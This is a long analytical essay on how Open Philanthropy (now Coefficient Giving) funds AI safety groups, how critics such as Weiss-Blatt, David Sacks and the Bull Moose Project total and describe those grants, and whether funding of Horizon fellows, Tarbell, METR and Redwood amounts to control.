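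By a rough estimate, about 60 percent of the money Open Philanthropy directed would still have been visible on Good Ventures' returns. ProPublica lists about $1.63 billion in charitable spending by the foundation up to June 2024, including some running costs. Open Philanthropy had directed more than $4 billion by November 2025. Subtracting about $1 billion for 2025 and $300 million for the second half of 2024 leaves roughly $2.7 billion by June 2024. The share is similar for the latest single year, with the foundation spending $377 million in the year to June 2024 and Open Philanthropy directing around $650 million in calendar 2024.

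This estimate could easily be off by 10 percentage points either way, because the totals may mix grants promised with grants paid and the periods don't match exactly. ProPublica also has returns for an older, separate entity called Good Ventures, which spent about $100 million in 2018 and ended the year with no assets. If that money went to outside charities, the visible share would be slightly higher. InfluenceWatch, a directory of political funders run by the conservative Capital Research Center, puts the combined grants of three bodies in the couple's network at almost $1.2 billion, which is much closer to the total on the tax returns than to the funder's own total.

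The visible share may well be above 60 percent for AI. The couple have given hundreds of millions of dollars to the Malaria Consortium over the years, yet Good Ventures' 2022–23 return lists no payment to it. If large global health grants tend to go through donor-advised funds, they would account for much of the 40 percent that isn't visible. But one year's return is weak evidence, since a payment could have fallen in a different year.

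Even without the database, critics would therefore have known the most important facts, namely that Moskovitz's foundation funded RAND, CSET, Horizon and the Center for AI Safety, and how much each received. The database gave them this information a year or more earlier, sorted most of it by cause, and added grants that critics could not have traced to the couple through tax returns. These advantages are large for a reporter on a deadline or a campaigner during a legislative session, but smaller for a researcher who can wait two years and already knows which names to look for.

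The law also limits how much the funder can keep private. Open Philanthropy left some politically sensitive grants out of its database, but any that Good Ventures paid for had to appear on Good Ventures' tax return. A critic could compare the two records and look for grants that were only on the return. The funder could avoid this disclosure by making its most sensitive grants through a donor-advised fund, although nothing in the public record shows that it has.

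Tax returns will probably show less about who paid for a grant as donors other than Good Ventures provide a larger share of the money, since those donors can give through Coefficient Giving's public charity or from their own donor-advised funds. But Good Ventures' returns will remain useful, because Coefficient Giving said when it changed its name that Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its giving.

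## How critics add up the grants, and where the totals mislead

Few people will read a list of several thousand grants, so most who have heard how much Open Philanthropy spends on AI have heard one large number, usually from a critic rather than from the funder. The critic chooses which funders and recipients to group together, adds up the grants, and gives the sum a name like "industrial complex" or "machine". A newspaper or an official then repeats the number and the name, but seldom the list behind them. The addition is mostly easy to follow. When a total misleads, it is usually because of which grants the critic included or how the people repeating it describe what the money was for.

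### The first half billion

The best-known totals come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. In *2023*, a December 2023 Techdirt essay on a year of alarm about AI, she wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy. She also counted the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer; the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX; and the Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes money from many donors. She took the amounts from the funders' websites and two public collections of grant data, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List.

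She left out grants for nearer-term concerns such as jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation, since her subject was the money behind fears of human extinction. That limit was sensible and made her total smaller. Her total also looks about right. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's funding of AI safety research at $336 million, which would leave roughly $160 million of her total for the other three funders. This is only a rough check, because the two figures probably cover different periods and kinds of grant.

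The total still has weaknesses that any sum of these lists would have. FTX collapsed in November 2022, before the Future Fund had paid all the grants it had promised, and the bankruptcy estate later tried to recover some of the money already paid. The Long-Term Future Fund has received money from Open Philanthropy, so some dollars may appear twice. If one funder gives $10 million to a second, which passes $9 million on to research groups, a critic who adds both lists gets $19 million, although the groups received only $9 million. Careful researchers remove such duplicates, as Rubens did.

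Even specialised funders support other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that about $29.4 million of the fund's $34.2 million went to AI that year. Some recipients work on several causes, so the post also gives a low figure that excludes their grants ($28.2 million) and a high one that counts those grants entirely as AI funding ($30.6 million). Few totals in political arguments include such a range.

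The half-billion-dollar figure was already in use before the Techdirt essay appeared. In late November 2023 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker complained that the money could have saved 100,000 lives if donors had spent it on malaria, which works out at $5,000 a life. Open Philanthropy's main donors were funding both AI and malaria work, and gave more to global health, but a reader could easily conclude from Pinker's complaint that they had chosen AI over malaria.

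### How the total passed a billion

Weiss-Blatt later raised the figure to over $1 billion by adding a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Her post on X, preserved in *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks, explains that two existing summaries, one of $500 million and one of $883 million, had both left out that money. With it included, she put them at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

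The $665 million was cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of Ethereum, gave to FLI in 2021. Unlike the other amounts, which are grants that funders had made, it is money that a nonprofit had received and could spend over decades. FLI also makes its own grants, so a total that includes both the gift and those grants will count some of the money twice.

Adding the gift also makes Buterin the main funder instead of Open Philanthropy, with 57 percent of the $1.1 billion total. Weiss-Blatt's earlier essay had said that Elon Musk provided nearly 90 percent of FLI's funds. That can't be true of everything FLI had received by then if Buterin had given it $665 million two years before. She makes better use of Buterin's crypto donation in a later Freethink essay, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, where she cites it as a reason to stop treating FLI as a small nonprofit.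 Reporters who cover FLI's lobbying should know how much money it has, whether or not it has spent it.

In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto czar, cited Weiss-Blatt's research in a post on X arguing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, an article for the business magazine Fortune, that Weiss-Blatt claimed a few donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or mitigate existential risk from AI. She named Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest. Sacks called the funding "propaganda money".

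By then the $1 billion figure was probably about right even without Buterin's gift. Weiss-Blatt had counted half a billion dollars up to 2023, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimated that Open Philanthropy alone gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and those of smaller funders would bring the total close to $1 billion.

Sacks's description of the money is much harder to defend. A great deal of it paid for technical research, which few members of the public ever see. Some of it does pay for persuasion, and FLI has been open about this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), FLI has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content since it launched a digital media accelerator in 2025, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. Other groups also spend money on publicity, so this isn't a full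 count, but an official needs much more evidence than this to call a billion dollars a public relations campaign.

Sacks cited polling as evidence that the propaganda had worked. In China, 83 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is very weak evidence of a few American donors' influence. The poll also doesn't measure the fear that the money was supposed to spread. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss. Weiss-Blatt had deliberately excluded grants for concerns like these from her original total, so Sacks was using grants related to one set of fears to explain public distrust that may come mostly from another.

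An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. The spokesperson did not dispute the total in the published reply.

### The $2.9 billion estimate

By October 2026 Weiss-Blatt's total had reached $2.879 billion, of which about $2.034 billion, or 71 percent, came from Coefficient Giving. That figure is hard to reach by counting only what the funder had paid out for AI. Open Philanthropy gave less than the entire half billion up to 2023. Counting all of it anyway, along with $100 million for 2024 (about twice what its technical AI safety team gave that year) and the bulletin's $400 million for 2025, gives $1 billion. Coefficient Giving would then have needed to pay out another $1 billion for AI in the first nine months of 2026,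 about as much as it planned to give in the whole year to everything other than GiveWell's charities.

The most likely explanation is that Weiss-Blatt's total includes money promised for later years, as Coefficient Giving's own headline total may. Transfers to other funders and grants for building up the effective altruism community could also have raised the figure. A total that includes promises is a fair guide to how large the field is likely to become, but it can overstate what groups have already spent, since a payment due in 2028 can't have funded lobbying for a bill that passed in 2025.

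Totals lose detail as other writers repeat them. David Wojick advises CFACT, a conservative group known mainly for opposing climate regulation. His guest post on a Substack newsletter about energy, *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All*, repeats a list from *AI Panic* of 36 groups that had together received almost half a billion dollars from Coefficient Giving. He calls the funder's AI safety grantees "action groups" that "raise the alarm they are being funded to address". That may describe some of them, but it is a poor description of Redwood Research, which does technical work. Wojick's readers could at least look up the groups through the list's links, whereas Sacks's listeners had only the total.

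### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published a much larger number in *The $43 Billion Machine*. According to its executive summary, a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic had "deployed" $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. The $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which the summary describes as the centre of the network.

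The $3.9 billion is close to the funder's total giving to all causes by late 2025, and only part of it was for AI. AlgorithmWatch's $336 million is a low estimate of that part, and the deliberately generous $1 billion worked out above is a high one. The table compares these with two other publicly known amounts.

| Part of the $3.9 billion | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI, low estimate | $336 million | 9% |
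| AI, high estimate | $1 billion | 26% |
| Malaria Consortium | $308 million | 8% |
| Criminal justice reform | $130 million | 3% |
| All other causes, if the high estimate for AI is right | about $2.5 billion | 63% |

AI's share was therefore between a tenth and a quarter. The last row includes the rest of the funder's global health grants, along with farm animal welfare, scientific research and pandemic preparedness. On the low estimate, one malaria charity received almost as much as all AI safety research.

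Buzzetti makes the problem worse in the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, by rounding the $5.9 billion up to $6 billion and saying that the groups spent it "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". By that description, antimalarial drugs for African children would count as support for Democrats and left-wing causes. He also describes the groups as "backed by Anthropic", although Open Philanthropy began making grants years before Anthropic existed.

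The other $37.8 billion, which makes up 86 percent of the headline figure, is money that nobody has yet given away. The same number appears in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions*, an article in a publication that covers AI and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer took an estimate from Forbes that each owns about 1.8 percent of the company and applied it to the $380 billion valuation from Anthropic's funding round of February 2026:

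0.8 × 0.018 × $380 billion ≈ $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion for all seven.

Without rounding, the total is $38.3 billion. It comes to $37.8 billion only if each founder's share is first rounded down to $5.4 billion, as Transformer did, so the Bull Moose Project very probably took its figure from this article or from someone who had read it. Transformer gave $37.8 billion as the value of the pledges if the estimate of the founders' shares was accurate and Anthropic went public at the same valuation. The Bull Moose summary omits these conditions and describes the $37.8 billion as money the donors have "publicly committed". Buzzetti rounds it up to $40 billion.

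The pledges aren't legally binding and don't reserve the money for AI policy, but the summary predicts tens of billions of dollars in "politically aligned philanthropic capital". Some of that money may well go to groups that want stricter AI laws, and the founders' ties to effective altruism make that more likely. But effective altruists also give heavily to global health, sometimes with money made from AI. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving will give some of its future gains from these investments to the foundation, which distributes bed nets. Its largest grant to the foundation so far, made in August 2026, is paying for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

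### Three versions of $611 million

The Bull Moose summary also says that the network's "combined political giving" exceeded $611 million and that 99.8 percent of it went to Democrats. In Buzzetti's press release, 99.8 percent is the Democratic share of political donations by Anthropic's founders, board members and employees only, so it doesn't cover Moskovitz, whose $135 million is more than a fifth of the $611 million. Applied to the whole total, the figure would mean that all the donors together gave only about $1.2 million to anyone but Democrats.

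The New York Post then produced a third version. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the newspaper cited the report for the claim that the donors had given $611 million to candidates, "dark money groups and so-called AI safety organizations" such as FLI. The 99.8 percent figure was now the share of the candidates who were Democrats. The Post's account conflicts with the Bull Moose summary, which calls all of the $611 million political. Some of it is charitable giving if the Post described it correctly. If the summary is right, the Post was wrong to say that money for politicians had gone to AI safety groups. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, called the passage "deceptive even for them", but careless copying would explain it just as well, since the summary and the press release already disagreed.

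The choice of donors also matters. The summary places Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings in the same "funder class" as Moskovitz. Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, sits on Anthropic's board, so he at least has a connection. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, has written a book urging optimism about AI. Including him in a network of AI "doomers" adds a lot of Democratic money from someone with very little concern about extinction.

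Moskovitz's own political giving is easier to establish because it appears in federal election records. The Bull Moose Project says that none of his $135 million went to Republicans. That is relevant to judging whether his philanthropy is nonpartisan, and it doesn't depend on the larger totals. But these were personal donations, separate from Coefficient Giving's $3.9 billion in grants, and the summary makes the two easy to confuse by mentioning them in the same sentence.

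### Old grants in a new story

Fox News used the grant records differently in February 2026, in a story about criminal justice that did not mention AI. It reported that Coefficient Giving was being criticised for "quietly funding" groups that wanted to defund the police or abolish Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It gave exact amounts for the grants, including $4,440,000 to JustLeadershipUSA, $3,259,100 to Color of Change and $1,927,640 to People's Action. "Quietly" is an odd description, since the funder had published its grants in this field.

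The main problem is that the story doesn't date most of the grants, although it does say that the largest recipient, the Alliance for Safety and Justice, got $11.75 million between 2016 and 2018. It also quotes some of the groups on events of 2026. People's Action called for defunding ICE that January, and the Free Migration Project called for abolishing it after an ICE agent killed an activist in Minnesota. A spokesperson told Fox News that Coefficient Giving had stopped making grants of this kind in 2021, but a reader could easily think it was paying for these campaigns.

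The funder's answer needs a qualification, which appears in the same story. In 2021 Open Philanthropy turned its criminal justice programme into a separate organisation, Just Impact, and gave it an initial $50 million over three and a half years. Open Philanthropy's staff no longer chose the grants, but its money probably continued to support criminal justice reform until about 2025. Counting only the funder's direct grants would miss this support, while adding the $50 million to Just Impact's own grants would count much of it twice.

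The choice of examples also gives a misleading idea of the scale. The seven groups that Fox News criticised by name received about $24.8 million, less than a fifth of the $130 million that Open Philanthropy spent on criminal justice reform. The Free Migration Project got $24,000. Fox News did report $612,000 for the American Conservative Union, which hosts the conference CPAC, and included the spokesperson's point that President Trump had signed one of the reforms enacted during the programme, the First Step Act of 2018. These details come later in the article, so readers who stop at the opening paragraphs get a less fair picture. Whatever their dates, most of the grants did go to progressive groups.

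### The claim that survives

Coefficient Giving dominates philanthropic funding for AI safety, and critics can show this without adding pledges, grants for bed nets or campaign donations. The bulletin's estimate of its AI safety spending in 2025 was about $400 million. SFF gave roughly $29 million to AI that year, and Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that funds work on AI misuse and on conflict, gave about $30 million in total, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. By that estimate, Coefficient Giving spent around 13 times as much on AI safety as either of them. Even if the estimate is a third too high, the ratio is about nine to one.

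Some grantees have depended on Open Philanthropy for almost all their funding. Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that it provided over 90 percent of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. News reports accurately presented the statement as a warning from industry leaders, but readers had good reason to want to know who funded the organisation behind it.

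The claim that one couple pays for AI safety should be limited to philanthropic funding, because the broader version is several years out of date. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes AI safety as having once been a "one-donor field" but says that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up institutes or research programmes. It also counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety startups. Companies have begun to fund nonprofits directly as well, and TNW reports that Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in them. Critics may well be right, however, that one couple pays for most of the independent groups pressing for stricter AI rules.

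Weiss-Blatt goes further, calling the ecosystem "not a grassroots movement" but "a top down one". Her own map of it contains hundreds of organisations. The grant totals support her on where the money comes from, but they don't show whether the donors also direct what the groups say.

Coefficient Giving could settle much of the argument about the size of its AI funding by publishing an annual figure, with payments and promises listed separately. It has the data to do this. In public replies, it has defended the purpose of its grants and corrected the dates of some of them. It declined to comment for the Inquirer's article.

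## From a grant to a claim of control

A grant record shows that one organisation paid another. Critics usually want to show that the donor also influences whom a group hires, what its staff believe or what its research finds. These claims concern what people did after the money arrived, which neither the grants database nor a tax return covers.

### What the inference requires

To get from a payment to control, a critic has to establish several things, and grant records supply only some of the evidence.

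| What a critic must show | Evidence that would show it | Do grant records supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The funder paid the group | A database entry or tax return | Yes |
| The group could not easily do without the money | The group's income from each donor | Rarely, since they cover one donor |
| The funder wants a particular result | Its public statements, or a financial stake in the result | Sometimes, through the stated purpose |
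| The funder has a way to press for that result | Grant conditions, a say in hiring, emails, accounts from staff | No |
| The group acted differently because of it | Earlier drafts, dropped projects, comparison with similar groups | No |

Even the second of these is hard for outsiders to settle, though it sounds like simple arithmetic. Weiss-Blatt put Open Philanthropy's share of the Center for AI Safety's funds at over 90 percent. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter essay about the money behind AI safety research, puts it at nearly half of the group's operating revenue between 2022 and 2023. Both figures could be right for different periods, because one large grant can make up most of a group's income one year and not recur the next.

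A conflict of interest is easier to prove than control. A critic only has to show that the funder could gain from a particular result and that the group can affect that result, whether or not anyone has behaved badly. Professions such as auditing have rules about these conflicts because improper influence is hard to detect. Open Philanthropy's critics often have decent evidence of a possible conflict but write as if they had shown control.

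### Horizon's fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of the technology fellows it places in Washington. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

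Very little of this came from grant records. They showed that Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows, and that it funded think tanks such as RAND and Georgetown's CSET. Horizon's website showed where fellows worked and what they had done before. An Open Philanthropy web page described "drafting legislation" as part of the job, and photographs showed two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI. The ethical objections and the denials came from interviews and statements. The database alone would have shown that Open Philanthropy had paid for a fellowship, but not which senators had fellows on their staff.

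Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that to avoid conflicts of interest, fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit its backers. Such laws might benefit them in several ways. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Asana. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing regime would entrench a few leading companies, because few others could comply with it.

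Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that such rules would burden the richest developers most and spare smaller companies with less dangerous systems. Many experts disagreed, according to Politico. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which also counts against the theory that licensing would serve Moskovitz's investment. Altman had supported licensing, but neither Moskovitz nor his foundation owned a stake in OpenAI.

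Stretton also said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That describes the programme poorly, because no AI company funded it. Moskovitz told Politico that any return on his Anthropic shares would go to philanthropy. But this was only a pledge, and he had not yet transferred the shares, so Stretton was right that there was at least a potential conflict.

Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even when Horizon's founders were running the programme as Open Philanthropy's consultants. But the reporting turned up a 2022 Open Philanthropy document which said that the fellowship would consider candidates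 "who share Open Philanthropy's interests" in catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The document is a fair indication of who Open Philanthropy hoped would apply, but it doesn't prove that anyone screened for beliefs.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He had a point about the money. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not give a total beyond the first $3 million, saying the number was "in flux". The $11.84 million on Good Ventures' tax return for 2022–23 was probably most of the new organisation's income. Horizon gained little by withholding the figure, since it was going to become public anyway.

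The evidence is thinnest on what the fellows changed. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said senior staff supervised his fellow. Senator Todd Young's office said his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which also contains some AI research provisions. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Offices have a reason to play down outside help, so these answers are weak evidence. But the story does not identify a provision that a fellow wrote or a position that a senator changed. Its clearest example of someone promoting a policy is an email about a licensing proposal, sent by a RAND researcher who wasn't a Horizon fellow.

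In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society. Levine and Zwetsloot had both cited the association's fellowships as a precedent for Horizon's. The second story weakened this defence because the precedent had the same problem more plainly, since these companies sold the products that Congress was considering regulating. Stretton's rule would bar both groups of fellows from working on AI bills, which would leave congressional offices with fewer people who understood the technology. Neither story shows that a funder told a fellow what to write.

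### The Tarbell Center and its reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds fellowships for reporters who cover AI, makes reporting grants and publishes Transformer. Coefficient Giving's records list two grants to it, totalling $3.7 million, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving had supplied most of its funding as of 2025.

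*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell had pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on mainstream and independent coverage of AI, and was starting a fund to make grants to newsrooms. That is more than twice the two recorded grants combined, so other donors are probably paying for part of it, or Coefficient Giving has made grants that it has not yet listed.

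In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, claimed on X that Tarbell "publishes AI Doom articles" in The Verge, Science, the LA Times, TIME and elsewhere (kevinnbass, 2026). Tarbell pays for the reporter or the reporting, but the outlets publish the articles and their editors decide what to run. A donor who wanted to plant a false story would have to get it past Tarbell, the reporter and the outlet's own editor.

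A donor who only wanted more coverage of AI risk would have a much easier job. Newsrooms are short of money, and few would turn down a capable reporter whose salary someone else pays. If Tarbell tends to choose reporters who already find the subject important, there will be more stories about it, and all of them could be accurate. This does influence what the public reads, and outlets should tell their readers when a story has this kind of funding.

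Protos reports that Tarbell says it does not let donors control its reporting. Almost any publication would say the same, so the statement alone is weak evidence of independence. How a publication covers its own funder is a better test. Transformer disclosed its funding in its article on the Anthropic pledges, which named Coefficient Giving among the organisations still troubled by the collapse of FTX. That is a mild example, and an article that seriously hurt Coefficient Giving would be stronger evidence.

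Bass's post lists outlets but gives no example of a story that a donor changed. Someone could test the broader charge by comparing stories by Tarbell's fellows with other AI stories from the same newsrooms, looking at whom the reporters quoted, what they left out and how often editors corrected the stories.

### METR, Redwood and the Anthropic shares

Bass's main target was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI agents can do and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. Earlier that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that frontier AI companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. Bass replied that METR could not be a third party because "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". His post had nearly 5 million views when Protos covered it, though Protos did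 not vouch for its accuracy.

He argues that METR cannot risk damaging Anthropic because many of its funders depend on the company. By his account, Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where they make up most of the portfolio, and Good Ventures is the main funder of a network of organisations, some of which fund METR. If Anthropic failed, he argues, many of these funders would fail too. If it prospers, METR will have more money available to it, as will groups like Tarbell that make people want evaluators.

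#### Who pays METR

METR's account of its funding contradicts the claim about the payroll. METR lists supporters including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list. METR also says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

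This last rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. Under that rule, Anthropic's staff could have become important donors after the company's listing.

There was once a direct link to Open Philanthropy. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which announced in September 2023 that its evaluations team would become independent, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Open Philanthropy gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022, by the count in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and the $1.25 million on Good Ventures' tax return is probably part of that. METR has since announced $71 million in new commitments over six months,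 roughly 47 times as much. (Protos turns this into $142 million a year, which assumes that METR will raise as much in the next six months and that none of the commitments cover several years.)

An indirect link is harder to rule out. METR's list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which combine money from several donors, and grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. Jaan Tallinn, that fund's main donor, led the 2021 round in which Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. METR's clearest financial connection to an Anthropic investor is therefore to Tallinn, whom Bass's post does not mention. The list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether his money makes up a large part of METR's income.

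METR does receive one thing of value from the companies it evaluates: free use of their models. It calls the amount "significant" but gives no dollar value, and says it uses the models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This could be worth a lot to an organisation that runs AI agents on long tasks all day.

#### What the shares are worth

Bass's claim about the shares is better supported, but his figures need correcting. Forbes India did not name the nonprofit vehicle that received the stake in early 2025. Moskovitz has since said the shares are "entirely in our foundation", which most naturally means Good Ventures, and Berger has said they did not go to Coefficient Giving. The tax return can't confirm this, because it groups private investments together without naming the companies.

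According to Bass, the stake was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. The $500 million is an estimate for mid-November 2025. The $7.7 billion is a ceiling. As Protos explains, Forbes put the holding at up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which had raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion:

0.008 × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion.

The actual stake was probably smaller. Anthropic's last funding round before the November estimate valued it at $183 billion, and $500 million would have been about 0.27 percent of that.

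Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83, and they closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The closing price valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which also counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive (The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). Good Ventures does not appear to have published a value for its stake since then, but the two estimates of the stake's size give a rough range for its value.

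| Assumed share of Anthropic | Value at $1.3 trillion | Value at $1.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 percent, from the November 2025 estimate | $3.5 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 0.8 percent, the Forbes ceiling | $10.4 billion | $14.4 billion |

Even the lower row may be too high, because Anthropic has issued new shares since 2025 and each older holding is now a smaller fraction of the company. Good Ventures could also have sold some of its shares.

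The claim that Anthropic makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio was probably wrong when Bass made it. The foundation's latest tax return reported $10.1 billion in assets. If the full $7.7 billion were added to that, Anthropic would have made up about 43 percent of the total. Its share could have passed half since the listing, but only if the stake is close to the ceiling.

Good Ventures would not collapse without Anthropic either. In November 2025, it had roughly $9.5 billion in other assets, and Moskovitz also had his personal fortune. Pew and Packard, which METR does name as funders, had large endowments decades before Anthropic existed.

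Bass is still right that the shares matter. They give the charitable foundation that holds them a reason to want Anthropic to do well, even though they can't make Moskovitz personally richer while it holds them. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a partial safeguard. It requires staff who investigate grants to disclose family ties, close friendships and financial interests that overlap with their work, and the organization's lawyers can recommend that a conflicted person step aside. But the policy deals with the private interests of individuals and does not mention shares owned by the foundation whose money they are recommending.

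#### Redwood's position

The argument fits Redwood Research better than METR. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving directed about $25 million to Redwood before the $36.6 million grant of November 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. The drop may look worse than it was, because charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the funder promises it. But it shows how much Redwood relies on a few large grants.

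That makes Redwood dependent on Coefficient Giving, but not necessarily on Anthropic. Its $36.6 million was less than half a percent of what Good Ventures held in other assets that month. The incident that Redwood helped investigate in 2026 was at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, so a funder with Anthropic shares would gain, if anything, from a harsh report. A critic who suspects bias should therefore look for unfairness to OpenAI as well as leniency towards Anthropic.

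Berger told Semafor that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". New donors may soon arrive whose wealth is in AI shares, and TNW draws a more careful conclusion from this than Bass does. If those shares fall, evaluators may lose funding just when investors and the public have new reasons to worry. This could happen even if every evaluator were honest.

#### Ties that don't appear in grant records

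Gyges (2026) makes a better case against METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and it has little to do with grants. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and Barnes herself has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The agreement that METR and Anthropic announced in September 2026 was for eight weeks.

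There are other ties of this kind that the grants database would not have helped Bass find. Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser to METR, and METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. METR's staff list now includes Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the OpenAI investigation as Redwood's chief scientist. Bass complained that people in this field "just shuffle between organizations", and METR's website provides evidence for this point.

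### Choosing people who already agree

A funder doesn't need to give orders if it can choose people who already share its views. RAND's president, for example, could decide how to spend Open Philanthropy's grants, but he was a prominent effective altruist before he received them. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes a May 2026 job advertisement in which Coefficient Giving described a move towards "strategy-driven creation of new grantees". This meant its staff would identify a gap in the field, recruit a founder and help start the organisation.

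The same essay quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project that asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and did not get it. He said the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The grant totals broadly support his claim about the funder's size, though an unsuccessful applicant may not be the fairest judge. He thought that, as a result, the field produced too little of the work it most needed. If he is right, the damage is research that nobody did, which is much harder to see than a finding that somebody changed. A field can also look more united than it is when people who doubt its assumptions don't apply for money or don't get it.

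Selection also has limits as an explanation. Levine told Politico that many of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophic risks, and some have contradicted each other in print. Many people also held their views before they had a funder. Someone who already feared that AI could cause a catastrophe, and wanted to work on the problem full-time, had few other funders to ask. One would therefore expect most grantees to agree with Open Philanthropy even if it never interfered. The same reasoning applies to a free-market think tank that opposed regulation for years before a technology company gave it a grant.

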